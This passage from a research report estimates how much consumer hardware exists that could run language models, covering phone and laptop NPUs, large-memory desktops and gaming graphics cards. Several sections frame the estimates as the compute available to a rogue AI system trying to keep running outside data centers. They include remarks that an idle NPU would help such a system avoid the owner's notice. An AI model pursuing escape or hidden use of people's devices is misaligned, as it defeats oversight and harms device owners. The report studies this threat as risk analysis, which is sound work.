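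For counting machines that could run a useful language model, the 16 GB memory requirement in Microsoft's standard matters much more than the 40 TOPS threshold. That much memory can hold an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits alongside Windows and a few programs. Apple rated the NPU in its M4 chip at 38 TOPS, which is below the threshold, but users wouldn't notice the difference.

### Forecasts and what happened

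Forecasts of AI PC sales have mostly been too high. In September 2024, Gartner expected sales of 114 million in 2025, or 43% of all PCs. By August 2025, it had cut this forecast to 77.8 million, or 31%. It also lowered its 2024 figure from 43 million to 38.1 million.

The 2024 forecast overestimated the share of PC buyers who would choose a model with an NPU, but it was close on total sales. It implied sales of about 266 million PCs in 2025, and Gartner later counted 270 million.

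In August 2025, Gartner expected AI PCs to make up 55% of the market in 2026. Six months later, it predicted they would not reach 50% until 2028. IDC (2025) expected most new PCs to be able to run generative AI by 2026. Counterpoint Research's *AI Advanced PCs to Surpass Half of Global Shipments in 2026* forecasts a share of about 59% for a class above its basic AI laptops. That is hard to reconcile with Gartner's latest forecast, since a stricter definition should give a smaller share.

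Long-range forecasts of laptops with NPUs are also now hard to reconcile with the expected size of the whole PC market. TechInsights' *AI Notebook PC Forecast* predicted 230.5 million such laptops in 2029, but IDC expects only 227 million PCs of all kinds in 2027 and 4% growth in 2028.

NPUs are still likely to spread, because Intel, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm now build them into most of their new laptop chips, and buyers will get one whether or not they want it. But a forecaster who took the published AI PC figures at face value in 2024 would have overestimated the 2025 additions by more than a third, and today's figures are probably too high as well.

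### How fast the chips improve

The makers' own ratings look like very fast progress:

| NPU | Advertised TOPS, with year of release |
|---|---|
| Apple, iPhones | 5 (2018), 11 (2020), 15.8 (2021), 17 (2022), 35 (2023), 35 (2024) |
| Apple, Macs | 11 (2020), 15.8 (2022), 18 (2023), 38 (2024) |
| Intel, laptops | 11 (2023), 48 (2024), 50 (2026) |
| AMD, laptops | 10 (2023), 50 (2024), 60 (2026) |
| Qualcomm, laptops | 45 (2024), 80 (2026) |

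Apple's ratings for its phone NPUs rose sevenfold in six years, or 38% a year, but they doubled in a single step in 2023 that may not reflect faster hardware. Within about two months, Apple released a phone chip rated at 35 TOPS and a Mac chip rated at 18, both with 16-core NPUs. The most likely explanation is that Apple had started rating phone chips with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers and hadn't yet done so for the Mac. If the whole doubling came from the change of format, the real growth was about 23% a year.

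Bryngelson's measurements imply even slower growth, of 10% a year. The measured peak was about 12 teraflops for an M1-generation NPU from 2020 and 19.6 for an M5 from 2025. Apple's advertised figures for its Macs rose about three and a half times between the M1 and the M4 alone.

Intel and AMD have each sharply raised the TOPS ratings of their neural processors only once, in 2024, when Microsoft's 40-TOPS requirement took effect. Since then, Intel's rating has risen by 4% and AMD's by 20%, while Qualcomm's has risen from 45 to 80 TOPS. A laptop maker that only needs the Copilot+ label has little reason to pay for more than 40 TOPS, and Intel at least seems to have used its chip area for other things. Intel matters most here because it supplied 56% of AI PC processors in 2025, according to TechInsights' *AI PC Processor Market Share 2025* (2026).

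Qualcomm and MediaTek, which make most of the chips in expensive Android phones, are harder to trace because they tend to advertise phone NPUs by their gain over the previous model. Qualcomm advertised a gain of 45% for its 2024 flagship and 37% for the 2025 one, and MediaTek said that its 2025 flagship NPU had twice the computing power of its predecessor. A maker can pick whichever comparison makes the new chip look best, so multiplying these gains together would give an upper limit at best. The one solid reference point is the 16 TOPS that *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* measured on the Xiaomi 15, which uses Qualcomm's 2024 flagship chip. That is less than half of what Apple advertised for its phone of the same year.

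A reasonable estimate for lasting improvement is 10–25% a year per device. The lower end is based on measurements, and the upper end on advertised figures corrected for number format.

### Spread and improvement

The total computing power of NPUs is the number in use multiplied by their average speed. Both are rising in laptops, but the number in use can't keep rising for long, because once nearly every PC has an NPU, most new NPUs will replace old ones.

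Extending the installed-base table to 2028 shows percentage growth slowing. By the same method, about 140 million PCs had NPUs at the end of 2025 and 218 million will at the end of 2026, an increase of 56%. If the share of new PCs with an NPU rises steadily to 50% in 2028 and total sales follow IDC's forecast, the count will grow 34% to about 293 million in 2027 and 28% to about 374 million in 2028.

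If the average chip also improves by 15% a year, the pool grows 1.56 × 1.15 = 1.79-fold in 2026 but only 1.47-fold in 2028. Once every PC has an NPU, the growth rate drops to the 15% that comes from better chips, or less if the number of PCs in use is shrinking. A forecaster who extended the 2026 growth rate of laptop NPUs for ten years would get a factor of about 340 (1.79¹⁰), whereas chip improvement alone gives a factor of four.

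The jump from about 10 TOPS to nearly 50 is also a one-time gain, though it spreads over years as people replace their laptops. Replacing a 2023 Intel laptop with a current one adds about 39 TOPS to the total, but the next upgrade, from a 2024 laptop to a 2026 one, adds two TOPS.

iPhones have already finished the spreading phase, since every new model has had an NPU for years. Android phones are further along than PCs at the expensive end, and it's less clear how far the cheap ones have come. The growth of the phone pool should therefore depend mainly on better chips and on how many phones people keep. If the number in use fell by 5% a year while the average chip improved by 15%, the pool would grow by about 9%.

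Keeping devices longer has only a small effect. If the average phone lasts five years instead of four, the average age of a phone in use rises from about two years to two and a half. The pool is then half a year further behind the newest chips, which lowers its performance by about 7% if chips improve by 15% a year. This drop happens once, and afterward the pool's performance grows as fast as before.

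### What one phone can run

Memory is the first limit on the size of the model a phone can run. Many recent phones have 8 GB, and the operating system and open apps use much of it. At 4 bits per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter model takes 2 GB and fits fairly comfortably, while an 8-billion-parameter model takes 4 GB and in practice needs a phone with 12 or 16 GB. IANS reports that phone makers have responded to the memory shortage partly by putting less memory in their phones, so this limit could tighten.

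The models phone companies have built for their own devices are about this size or smaller. Apple described its on-device model in 2025 as having about 3 billion parameters at 2 bits each, which comes to less than 1 GB. Google's open-weight Gemma 3n, from the same year, has versions that need about as much memory as ordinary models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Enthusiasts run somewhat larger models, and the Xiaomi 15 ran one with 7 billion parameters in the tests described earlier.

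Models of this size can summarize a message, translate or answer simple questions. Long tasks are harder, partly because the cache grows with each token. Llama 3 8B's cache takes about 131 KB per token, so an agent that has read and written 32,000 tokens, which is not many for software work, would need 4.2 GB for the cache on top of 4 GB for the weights. That memory requirement alone would prevent most phones from running the agent, though newer models often use smaller caches.

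Memory bandwidth then limits the speed. The iPhone 16 Pro can generate at most 30 tokens per second with a 2 GB model and 15 with a 4 GB model. The lower speed is still faster than most people read, so it's fine for conversation, but it is very slow for an agent that has to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before each step.

Heat and battery capacity limit how long a phone can run a language model. Suppose a phone draws 5 watts while writing 20 tokens per second, and its battery holds 15 watt-hours, a typical size. The battery would run out after three hours and about 216,000 tokens. A phone on a charger could continue, but it would slow down as it warmed up, and its owner would notice the constant heat.

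Replacing Apple's advertised 35 TOPS with the 16 that researchers measured on the Xiaomi 15 cuts the opening estimate for a billion phones from the equivalent of 17.7 million H100s to 8.1 million. Comparing memory bandwidth instead happens to give about 18 million, but only if each H100 serves a single user, as each phone does.

A fairer comparison for text generation assumes that each H100 serves many users at once. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 could in theory generate about 124,000 tokens per second, while the phone's limit is 30. A billion phones, each holding one conversation, would then match about 240,000 H100s, one seventy-fifth of the headline number.

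The true value for a rogue system is probably above 240,000, because the system could use more of each phone's arithmetic capacity by running several short tasks at once, but memory and heat would keep it well below 8 million. Both figures assume that all of the billion phones are available all day, but not that they work together on a single model.

### Why laptop NPUs sit idle

Much of the AI software that people run on laptops uses the graphics processor instead of the NPU, even though a laptop's NPU ought to be more useful than a phone's. A laptop has more memory, better cooling and a power cord.

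A device's graphics processor is often faster than its neural processor (NPU), as it was in Bryngelson's tests of Apple's M5. Moving a chatbot to the NPU therefore mainly saves battery power, which matters little when the device is plugged in.

NPUs are also harder to program for than graphics processors. Graphics processors have had common programming interfaces for decades, and code for one generation usually runs on the next, while Intel, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm each have their own tools for NPUs. Many NPUs also work best when the programmer fixes the size of every calculation in advance, which is awkward for language models because their text grows with every token. A developer can reach almost everyone, including owners of older machines, by supporting the graphics processor, whereas supporting four kinds of NPU takes a lot of work to save some power on a minority of laptops.

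Microsoft and the chipmakers are trying to reduce that work. TBR's *Supply Chain Threatens the Rise of AI PC in 2026* describes Microsoft tools that help Windows developers use the main processor, graphics processor and NPU. Gartner predicted that 40% of software vendors would prioritize AI features that run on the PC by the end of 2026, up from 2% in 2024. That may be optimistic, given how Gartner's sales forecasts turned out.

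Microsoft has weakened the case for its own 40-TOPS NPU standard. Engadget reports that newer Windows features, such as voice commands and an assistant that can analyze what's on the screen, run in the cloud and don't need an NPU that fast. Futurum Group says buyers are reluctant to pay for Copilot+ machines because the AI features they see mostly run on remote servers.

An idle NPU could in principle be useful to a rogue system, because the owner would be less likely to notice if the system drained less power and left the graphics processor free. But the system would first have to solve the same programming problems as everyone else, once for each kind of chip.

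Having an NPU is a poor test of whether a laptop counts as AI-capable. A five-year-old gaming laptop has no NPU and appears in none of the AI PC figures, but its graphics card may run a small model faster than a new Copilot+ machine can. Gartner's count does include a new budget laptop with an NPU and 8 GB of memory, which can barely hold a model at all. A better method would sort laptops by memory and then rate each by its fastest processor, but shipment reports rarely give enough detail for that. The figure of 218 million PCs with NPUs is therefore best read as a measure of how widely one kind of chip has spread. The number of laptops that can run a small model is almost certainly larger.

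## Counting desktops with large unified memory

Far fewer computers can run a large model than a small one. A model with 100 billion parameters takes 50 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, which rules out phones, most laptops and every gaming card. Desktops with large unified memory can hold it, and Apple, Nvidia and AMD were all selling chips for such machines in late 2026. To keep a strong model running outside a data center, a rogue system would probably need one or more of these desktops.

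### Why one pool of memory helps, and what it costs

When a model is too big for the graphics card in an ordinary gaming desktop, part of it has to stay in main memory, which is much slower. Suppose a 50 GB model runs on a desktop with an RTX 5090, with 30 GB on the card and 20 GB in main memory. For each token, the card reads its share in about 17 milliseconds, while the main processor takes 222 milliseconds to read the rest at a typical 90 GB per second. The computer generates about four tokens per second, and the card is idle more than 90% of the time.

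A unified-memory machine avoids this split, but its memory is slower than a gaming card's. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can move at once, multiplied by the number of transfers per second. AMD's newest large-memory chip has a connection 256 bits (32 bytes) wide and makes 8.533 billion transfers per second, for a bandwidth of 273 GB per second. The RTX 5090's connection is twice as wide and its memory chips run more than three times as fast, but each chip holds little data, so only 32 GB fits on the card.

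At 273 GB per second, reading the 50 GB model takes 183 milliseconds, so the AMD machine would generate between five and six tokens per second, only slightly more than the gaming desktop with its split memory. Apple gets much higher speeds from a similar kind of memory by making the connection about four times as wide, which requires a larger and more expensive chip.

### The machines on sale in late 2026

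Apple's Mac Studio has the highest memory bandwidth of the group. Its top chip, the M5 Ultra, reaches 1.2 TB per second, 50% more than the previous model's 819 GB per second (Apple, 2026). Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small box for AI developers, has a bandwidth of 273 GB per second. Other companies make most of the computers that use AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips, but AMD sells one of its own, the Ryzen AI Halo. The version with up to 192 GB of memory starts at $7,299, according to *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495* (Lilly, 2026).

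| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Arithmetic | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, fastest M5 Ultra | 96, 256 or 512 GB | 1,228 GB/s | about 120 teraflops | under 450 W | $6,799 (96 GB) to $22,299 (512 GB) |
| DGX Spark | 64 or 128 GB | 273 GB/s | about 60 teraflops | 240 W power supply | $4,999 or $6,995 |
| Desktops with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 | 192 GB | 273 GB/s | up to 76 TOPS without the NPU | 120–160 W | $6,399 to $7,399 |

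The figures for arithmetic speed are the roughest. Apple says only that the M5 Ultra has up to 4.3 times the peak AI computing power of the M3 Ultra. The M3 Ultra's core count and clock speed imply about 28 teraflops, which puts the M5 Ultra near 120, or 0.12 of an H100. The DGX Spark has 6,144 graphics cores, 28% as many as an RTX 5090. At similar clock speeds and with 32-bit running totals, that gives about 60 teraflops, or 0.06 of an H100. TechSpot's *One of the first Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 PCs costs $7,399* reports a rating of 131 TOPS for the whole AMD chip and 55 for its NPU, which leaves at most 76 for the graphics and main processors together.

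The power figure for the Mac is also indirect. *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the journalist Jason Snell, who says Apple representatives showed a picture of four Mac Studios running from one wall outlet. A standard American outlet supplies at most 1,800 watts, or 450 watts for each machine. All of these computers can run day and night without the battery and heat problems of a phone.

The largest memory sizes are still available, but they have become very expensive. Apple announced the 512 GB Mac Studio in August and began taking orders at the end of October, with delivery in late November or early December. Upgrading from 96 GB to 512 GB costs $15,500, or about $37 per extra gigabyte (Miller, 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*). The 256 GB version costs $4,000 more than the 96 GB one, and moving from 256 GB to 512 GB costs another $11,500, nearly three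 times as much.

Nvidia and AMD's partners charge similar amounts for extra memory. The 128 GB DGX Spark costs $1,996 more than the 64 GB one, or $31 per gigabyte. HardverFokusz.hu's *Előrendelhető az AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro 400+ sorozat* (2026) reports that upgrading one AMD desktop from 128 to 192 GB adds €2,199, or €34 per gigabyte.

The worldwide memory shortage has raised the price of computers too. Nvidia launched the 128 GB DGX Spark at $3,999. *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) reports that some buyers could still get one for close to that in September, but the price rose to $6,995 on October 2. The new 64 GB version costs $1,000 more than the 128 GB version did at launch. AMD's 128 GB Ryzen AI Halo sold for $3,999 in June, according to *AMD Tackles NVIDIA's $4679 DGX Spark AI PC* (Mujtaba, 2026). By late September, the cheapest computer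 with the newer AMD chip and 192 GB of memory cost $6,399, according to *Somehow, this $6,399 mini PC is the bargain pick, but why?* (Udinmwen, 2026).

At these prices, the DGX Spark is hard to justify on speed alone. The fastest M5 Ultra with 96 GB costs $196 less than the 128 GB Spark and has four and a half times the memory bandwidth. The Spark's advantages are very fast network ports and the ability to run the same Nvidia software as data-center chips. AMD's machines offer the most memory for the money. The cheapest complete computer costs about $33 per gigabyte, versus $44 for the Mac with the most memory and $55 for the 128 GB Spark.

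### A 35 GB model and a trillion-parameter one

Every machine in the table can hold the dense 70-billion-parameter model that was slightly too big for an RTX 5090. At 4 bits it takes 35 GB, so the highest possible writing speed for one user depends on the bandwidth:

- At 273 GB per second (DGX Spark or AMD), it is about 8 tokens per second.
- At 819 GB per second (the older M3 Ultra), it is about 23.
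- At 1,228 GB per second (M5 Ultra), it is about 35.

An agent that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before acting would need at least 21 minutes on the DGX Spark or the AMD machine and about five minutes on the M5 Ultra.

The second example, Mistral Large 4, is much larger, with a trillion parameters. Mistral released its weights in October 2026. At exactly 4 bits each, the parameters take 500 GB, so a 512 GB Mac Studio seems to have just enough memory to hold them.

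In practice, 4-bit formats also store a scaling factor for each small block of parameters, which usually brings the average to 4.25 or 4.5 bits per parameter. The model then takes 531 or 562 GB. But computer makers count memory in powers of two, so a "512 GB" machine holds about 550 billion bytes. The 4.25-bit version would fit, with about 19 GB left for the operating system and the cache, but the 4.5-bit version wouldn't. A user who wanted room for long tasks would have to compress the model further, perhaps losing some accuracy, or buy a second machine.

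Udinmwen reports that the $6,399 AMD machine is advertised as able to run a model with 320 billion parameters. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, that model takes 160 GB, which according to TechSpot is the most that another desktop with the same chip and memory can assign to its graphics processor. This seems to leave almost no memory for the cache, and the model would be much more practical at 3 bits.

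### How mixture-of-experts models change the speed

A dense trillion-parameter model would be nearly useless on a desktop, because even the M5 Ultra could read its 500 GB of weights only about 2.5 times per second, which limits it to about 2.5 tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size that uses 40 billion parameters per token still needs 500 GB of memory, but the chip reads only 20 GB per token, which raises the limit to 61 tokens per second.

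The time needed to read a long prompt, by contrast, depends on arithmetic speed. At two operations per parameter, the same model needs about 80 billion operations per token. The M5 Ultra could in theory read 1,500 tokens per second, so a 100,000-token prompt would take a little over a minute. The older M3 Ultra would need almost five minutes. Coding agents constantly read long files, so the M5 Ultra's extra arithmetic speed may help them more than its extra bandwidth.

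### Measured speeds

The journalist Federico Viticci, whom Tsai also quotes, reports that his M3 Ultra Mac Studio runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at an average of 35 tokens per second. The Mac's memory bandwidth is 819 GB per second, so it can read at most 23 GB for each token at that speed, and the result fits the formula for a mixture-of-experts model.

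Viticci then predicts more than 120 tokens per second on the M5 Ultra, assuming a fourfold improvement. That is probably too high, because Apple's fourfold figure describes arithmetic speed, while memory bandwidth rose by only 50%. A better prediction is about 52 tokens per second. Confusing arithmetic speed with token generation speed in the same way would make a forecast for this whole class of desktops more than twice as high as it should be.

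Nvidia has published its own test of the Nemotron-3.5 Lightning model on the DGX Spark. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* reports 73.4 tokens per second on coding problems, and 126.9 with a software feature called DSpark. The gains were smaller on two other tests, from about 73 tokens per second to 105 on one and 109 on the other.

The starting speed implies that the chip reads less than 4 GB per token, so Nvidia chose a model that suits a machine with little memory bandwidth. The gain from DSpark seems to come from drafting, which works best on predictable text such as code, because DSpark helped most on code. If so, owners of these machines can expect some further speedups from software, but the largest speedup in Nvidia's test was only a factor of 1.7.

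None of this is strong evidence. Viticci's result is one person's experience with one model, and Nvidia had an incentive to publish a flattering test. The bandwidth limits are better evidence because they don't depend on who ran the benchmark.

### Linking several desktops

Someone who needs more memory than one machine offers can connect several on the same desk. The two main ways to divide a model between them have quite different effects on speed.

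The simpler way to split a model across machines is to give each one a consecutive group of layers. Each machine runs its layers and passes a small result to the next. Together, the machines can hold a bigger model, but a single conversation runs no faster than it would on one machine with enough memory, because only one machine works at a time. Running several tasks at once can keep all the machines busy.

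The other way splits every layer across all the machines, so that they read their parts of the model at the same time. This can speed up a single conversation, but the machines have to combine their results after each step. A model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer needs 120 exchanges for every token. Each exchange carries little data, so delay matters more than the cable's capacity. If each exchange took a tenth of a millisecond, they would add 12 milliseconds to every token, and a cluster that could otherwise write 50 tokens per second would drop to about 31.

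Apple reduces the delay by letting one Mac access another's memory directly over a Thunderbolt 5 cable. It says four linked Mac Studios run AI models up to three times as fast as one. That would be 75% of the ideal fourfold speedup, which is plausible for a carefully chosen model, but this is Apple's best case, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

The DGX Spark has network ports that carry 200 gigabits per second. Funk points out that these ports will matter more to buyers of the 64 GB version, who need extra machines sooner. Two 64 GB Sparks cost $9,998, about $3,000 more than one 128 GB Spark, and have the same total memory and twice the combined bandwidth. The AMD desktop that TechSpot describes has two ordinary 10-gigabit network ports, though its maker, Minisforum, also promotes it for clusters.

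The trillion-parameter model at 4.25 bits could run on four of the cheapest AMD machines, which would cost $25,596, or on five 128 GB Sparks, which would cost $34,975. One 512 GB Mac is cheaper than either group and probably faster, but it has much less memory to spare.

Two such Macs cost $44,598 and have more memory than a server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB, but only about one-eleventh of its bandwidth. A small group of desktops can therefore hold nearly anything that a standard H100 server can, but it serves far fewer tasks at a time. This partly counters an interviewee's claim in *Signals in the Noise* that frontier systems need at least eight to sixteen data-center GPUs, though desktops can replace the memory of those chips much more easily than their speed.

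### How many of these machines exist

None of the three companies publishes sales figures for these products, so any count depends heavily on guesses. The following estimate covers desktops with at least 96 GB of unified memory at the end of 2026.

Canalys' figures imply that Apple sold roughly 23 million Macs in 2024. The Mac Studio is an expensive niche product, so we assume that it makes up 1–3% of sales and that between a quarter and half of its buyers choose 96 GB or more of memory. At that rate, Apple would sell between 230,000 and 1.4 million of these high-memory machines over four years.

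Nvidia's revenue puts a loose limit on how many DGX Sparks it could have sold. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. The remaining $8.2 billion presumably includes the Spark along with gaming cards, workstation graphics and chips for cars. If that remainder stayed the same for a year and the Spark made up 1–5% of it, Nvidia would have sold between 80,000 and 410,000 at $4,000 each. The true number could be higher for the same revenue, because Nvidia earns less on a version that Dell or ASUS builds and sells.

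AMD's machines are even harder to count, because many of the sellers are small brands and AMD's chip also goes into laptops. An estimate of 50,000 to 300,000 AMD desktops with enough memory is little more than a guess.

| Product line | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio | 230,000 | 1,400,000 |
| DGX Spark and partners' versions | 80,000 | 410,000 |
| Ryzen AI Max desktops | 50,000 | 300,000 |
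| Total | 360,000 | 2,110,000 |

The total is very roughly one million. Every line in the table depends on an assumed percentage that could be off by a factor of three, so the range is not a proper confidence interval. A total as high as ten million would be surprising, though, because these machines would then account for several percent of all PCs sold in a year, and market research firms would probably have noticed.

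A million machines, each with 6–12% of an H100's arithmetic power, together have as much as 60,000 to 120,000 H100s. With 128 GB each, they have as much memory as 1.6 million H100s, though machines in different homes can't usefully pool it.

Only a 512 GB Mac could hold a trillion-parameter model by itself. Apple also offered that much memory with the M3 Ultra, so some 512 GB Macs were in use before the new ones arrived. There are probably tens of thousands at most. That is far fewer than the billions of phones, but a rogue system wouldn't need many of these Macs to keep running.

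### How fast the class could grow

Memory bandwidth, which matters most for how fast these machines generate text, is improving slowly. The bandwidth of Apple's top desktop chip rose from 800 GB per second in 2022 to 1,228 in 2026, or about 10% a year. AMD's rose from 256 to 273 GB per second with the latest generation, though its maximum memory grew by half. Arithmetic speed has grown faster. Apple says the M5 Ultra is up to 9.8 times as fast as the M1 Ultra, but much of that gain comes from adding special matrix circuits to the graphics processor, which Apple can do only once.

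The number of machines could grow much faster because so few exist. If buyers add 400,000 a year to a base of one million, the base grows by 40% in the first year and by a smaller percentage each year after that. If 1% of the 227 million PCs that IDC expects in 2027 had this much unified memory, the base would more than triple that year. That seems unlikely during a memory shortage, because at 128 GB each, those 2.3 million computers would need about 290 million gigabytes, which would cost buyers around $9 billion at Nvidia's upgrade price.

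Nvidia's RTX Spark, a chip for Windows computers, is the best candidate for bringing these machines to people other than AI developers. It is available in versions with up to 128 GB of memory (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops*). Laptops with the chip started at $2,599 (Roach, 2026, *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices*) and began shipping on October 16. Small desktops from ASUS, Dell and MSI followed on November 18 (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*).

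The low starting price deserves little weight for now. It is barely half of what Nvidia's partners charge for a 64 GB DGX Spark, so the cheapest RTX Spark laptops probably have considerably less than 64 GB of memory. Forecasting as if every RTX Spark computer had 128 GB would repeat the mistake of counting every PC with an NPU as able to run a useful model.

Apple's entry-level Mac Studio shows the same pressure on prices. Stout's *Mac Studio M5 Max, M5 Ultra* reports that the price rose 25%, to $2,499. That model has far less memory than the largest configurations.

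The clearest sign that these desktops had moved beyond a niche market would be a 128 GB computer sold in ordinary shops as a standard model for less than about $2,500. Another would be software, such as a coding assistant or a game, that sold well despite needing 64 GB or more of unified memory. Sales data would settle the question if IDC or Gartner began reporting PC sales by memory size, or if Nvidia reported Spark revenue separately. Until then, a rise in the number of models on sale is weak evidence of wider demand, because a dozen brands can sell nearly identical AMD computers to the same small group of developers.

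## Counting gaming graphics cards and forecasting the next generations

Probably between 110 and 250 million gaming graphics cards in use have at least 8 GB of memory, which is enough to run an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. These cards outnumber large unified-memory desktops by more than a hundred to one. Unlike phones, they run on wall power or large batteries, have fans, and work with software that AI developers already use.

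The range is wide because nobody counts the cards directly. One source tracks the number of cards shipped by manufacturers, another surveys the computers people play games on, and the two give very different totals.

### Cards shipped

The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counts shipments of add-in boards, the graphics cards that plug into a desktop computer. The firm reports in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* that 12.5 million shipped in the second quarter of 2026, 6.6% more than a year earlier.

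Most of the figures for earlier quarters come from the same firm's press releases. TechPowerUp reposted 8.7 million and 9.5 million for the first two quarters of 2024, and I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) gives 8.1 million for the third. I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* gives 9.2 million for the first quarter of 2025, so the 27% rise implies about 11.7 million for the second. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, reports 12.0 million for the third quarter of 2025.

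The table applies the survival curve from the PC estimate to these shipments and extends it by one year. The figures for the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025 and the second half of 2026 are estimates, and the totals before 2024 are approximate.

| Year of sale | Cards shipped (millions) | Share in use at end of 2026 | Still in use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 42 | 35% | 15 |
| 2021 | 49 | 50% | 25 |
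| 2022 | 38 | 65% | 25 |
| 2023 | 31 | 80% | 25 |
| 2024 | 35 | 90% | 31 |
| 2025 | 44 | 97% | 43 |
| 2026 | 45 | 100% | 45 |
| Total | | | about 210 |

This total excludes laptops with their own graphics chips. If makers sell 20 million of these laptops a year and people keep them as long as desktop cards, they add about 100 million, bringing the total to 310 million. Perhaps 80% of these have 8 GB or more, which gives the upper estimate of 250 million.

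Shipments overstate the number of gaming cards in homes because some cards go into office computers and workstations, and others go to AI companies. In September 2026, 3DMGame's *英伟达RTX 60系列最新曝料* (2026) linked to a report that AI companies were buying RTX 5090s in bulk to build servers, and that some shops were asking more than $5,000 for one.

Peddie also forecasts the installed base, but the forecasts are hard to use. In late 2024 the firm expected 119 million boards by 2028, a year later it expected 152 million by 2029, and now it expects 193 million by 2030. The latest forecast includes a decline of 2.5% a year from 2025. If that rate applies to the installed base, there were about 219 million boards in 2025, close to the table's total. But the same calculation for the previous forecast gives 157 million in 2024, and the base can't have grown by 62 million in a year when makers shipped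 about 44 million. Either the firm changed its method or the rate applies to something else, so the match with the table may be a coincidence.

Short-term forecasts have been inaccurate too. According to I-Connect007, Peddie expected the market for PCs and graphics cards to shrink by almost 10% in 2026. Instead, card shipments in the first half of the year were about 14% higher than a year earlier. Peddie thinks people rushed to buy before prices rose further, and sales of expensive cards rose the most. If that's right, some of these buyers would otherwise have bought in 2027, and sales that year could be weak.

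### Cards in use on Steam

Valve runs Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and each month it publishes data on the hardware of users who agree to a survey. The survey covers machines in use, including laptops, so a count based on it needs no survival curve. The results are only percentages, so the count also needs the total number of computers from another source.

The last firm number is from October 2018, when Wccftech reported 90 million monthly users. Growth of 5–8% a year since then would give 133 to 167 million by late 2026, so 150 million is a reasonable guess. In November, about 75% of surveyed computers had 8, 12, 16 or 24 GB of graphics memory, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). Adding a small allowance for the 32 GB RTX 5090 gives a lower estimate of about 114 million capable cards.

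The survey has several biases:

- It covers only Steam users who opt in, which leaves out people who play elsewhere and people who bought a card for work.
- The mix of countries shifts from month to month. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* notes that the RTX 5070 took first place in February and September 2026 during spikes in the number of users with Chinese-language systems.
- It mixes graphics cards with the graphics circuits inside ordinary processors. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, gives AMD 19.2% of Steam computers and Intel 8%, while TechSpot reports that they had 7% and 1% of card shipments in late 2025. Built-in graphics probably explain most of the difference.
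- Some models go missing. AMD's best current card, the RX 9070 XT, was absent for a long time and then appeared just behind Nvidia's RTX 5080, as Tom's Hardware's *Radeon RX 9070 XT finally appears in Steam Hardware Survey* describes.

The memory figures have another problem. PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* reports that 16 GB became the most common size in July 2026, at 25.9% of computers. *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* (Lilly, 2026) suggested that this might be an anomaly. In November, the 16 GB share fell by 9.28 points, while the 8 GB and 12 GB shares rose by about 8 points each. People replacing their cards can't explain such a large change in one month, and the survey's list of card models barely changed. Judd suspects a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory. In February, NewMaxx (2026) reposted a headline, in *Valve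 owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings*, suggesting that Valve had already admitted to misreporting the memory of some cards.

The two sources differ partly because they measure different populations. Steam misses many active cards, and the shipment method counts many that no gamer uses. The true number for this purpose should lie between them. The figure used below is about 170 million, the geometric midpoint of the range.

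### How much of the total the best cards supply

Multiplying each card's share by its speed shows which cards matter most. *Steam GPU by usage %*, an anonymous spreadsheet from May 2024, uses gaming benchmark scores for this calculation. Its author warns that more than 10% of Steam's graphics processors appear only as "Other". In that data, Nvidia's RTX cards, the ones with special circuits for matrix multiplication, made up 44% of the total.

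Grouping cards by memory makes a complete list of models unnecessary. The next table gives each group one typical speed in dense 16-bit teraflops with 32-bit running totals, which is the headline measure. The share for 32 GB cards is an assumption.

| Memory | Share of Steam computers | Typical speed (teraflops) | Share of total arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.0% | 30 (RTX 4060) | 27% |
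| 12 GB | 20.8% | 44 (between RTX 3060 and RTX 5070) | 24% |
| 16 GB | 17.1% | 88 (RTX 5070 Ti) | 39% |
| 24 GB | 2.3% | 118 (between RTX 3090 and RTX 4090) | 7% |
| 32 GB | 0.5% | 210 (RTX 5090) | 3% |

Cards with 24 GB or more of memory are under 4% of capable cards and supply about 10% of the arithmetic, so the total doesn't depend much on a few enthusiasts with very expensive cards. The most popular single model, the RTX 5070, is in 3.68% of Steam computers and supplies about 6% of the arithmetic.

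Capable cards average 51 teraflops, or 5.1% of an H100, so 170 million of them equal about 8.7 million H100s (range 5.9 million to 12.8 million). This is similar to the upper limit for a billion phones, but much more of the gaming cards' computing power is usable. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because laptop chips are slower than desktop cards with the same name.

The suspicious memory data have little effect on this total. Using October's shares for the 8, 12 and 16 GB groups would raise arithmetic performance per Steam computer by only 6%. But it would raise the share of computers with at least 16 GB from 20% to 29%, so the number of homes that could run a model needing 16 GB is uncertain by about half.

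The count is much smaller for stronger models. About 6 million cards have 24 GB or more of memory, and perhaps a million of those are RTX 5090s.

### From the RTX 20 series to the RTX 50 series

Nvidia has released four generations of RTX gaming cards. The table shows the top card and a mid-range card from each generation, using Nvidia's specifications and the same measure of arithmetic as before.

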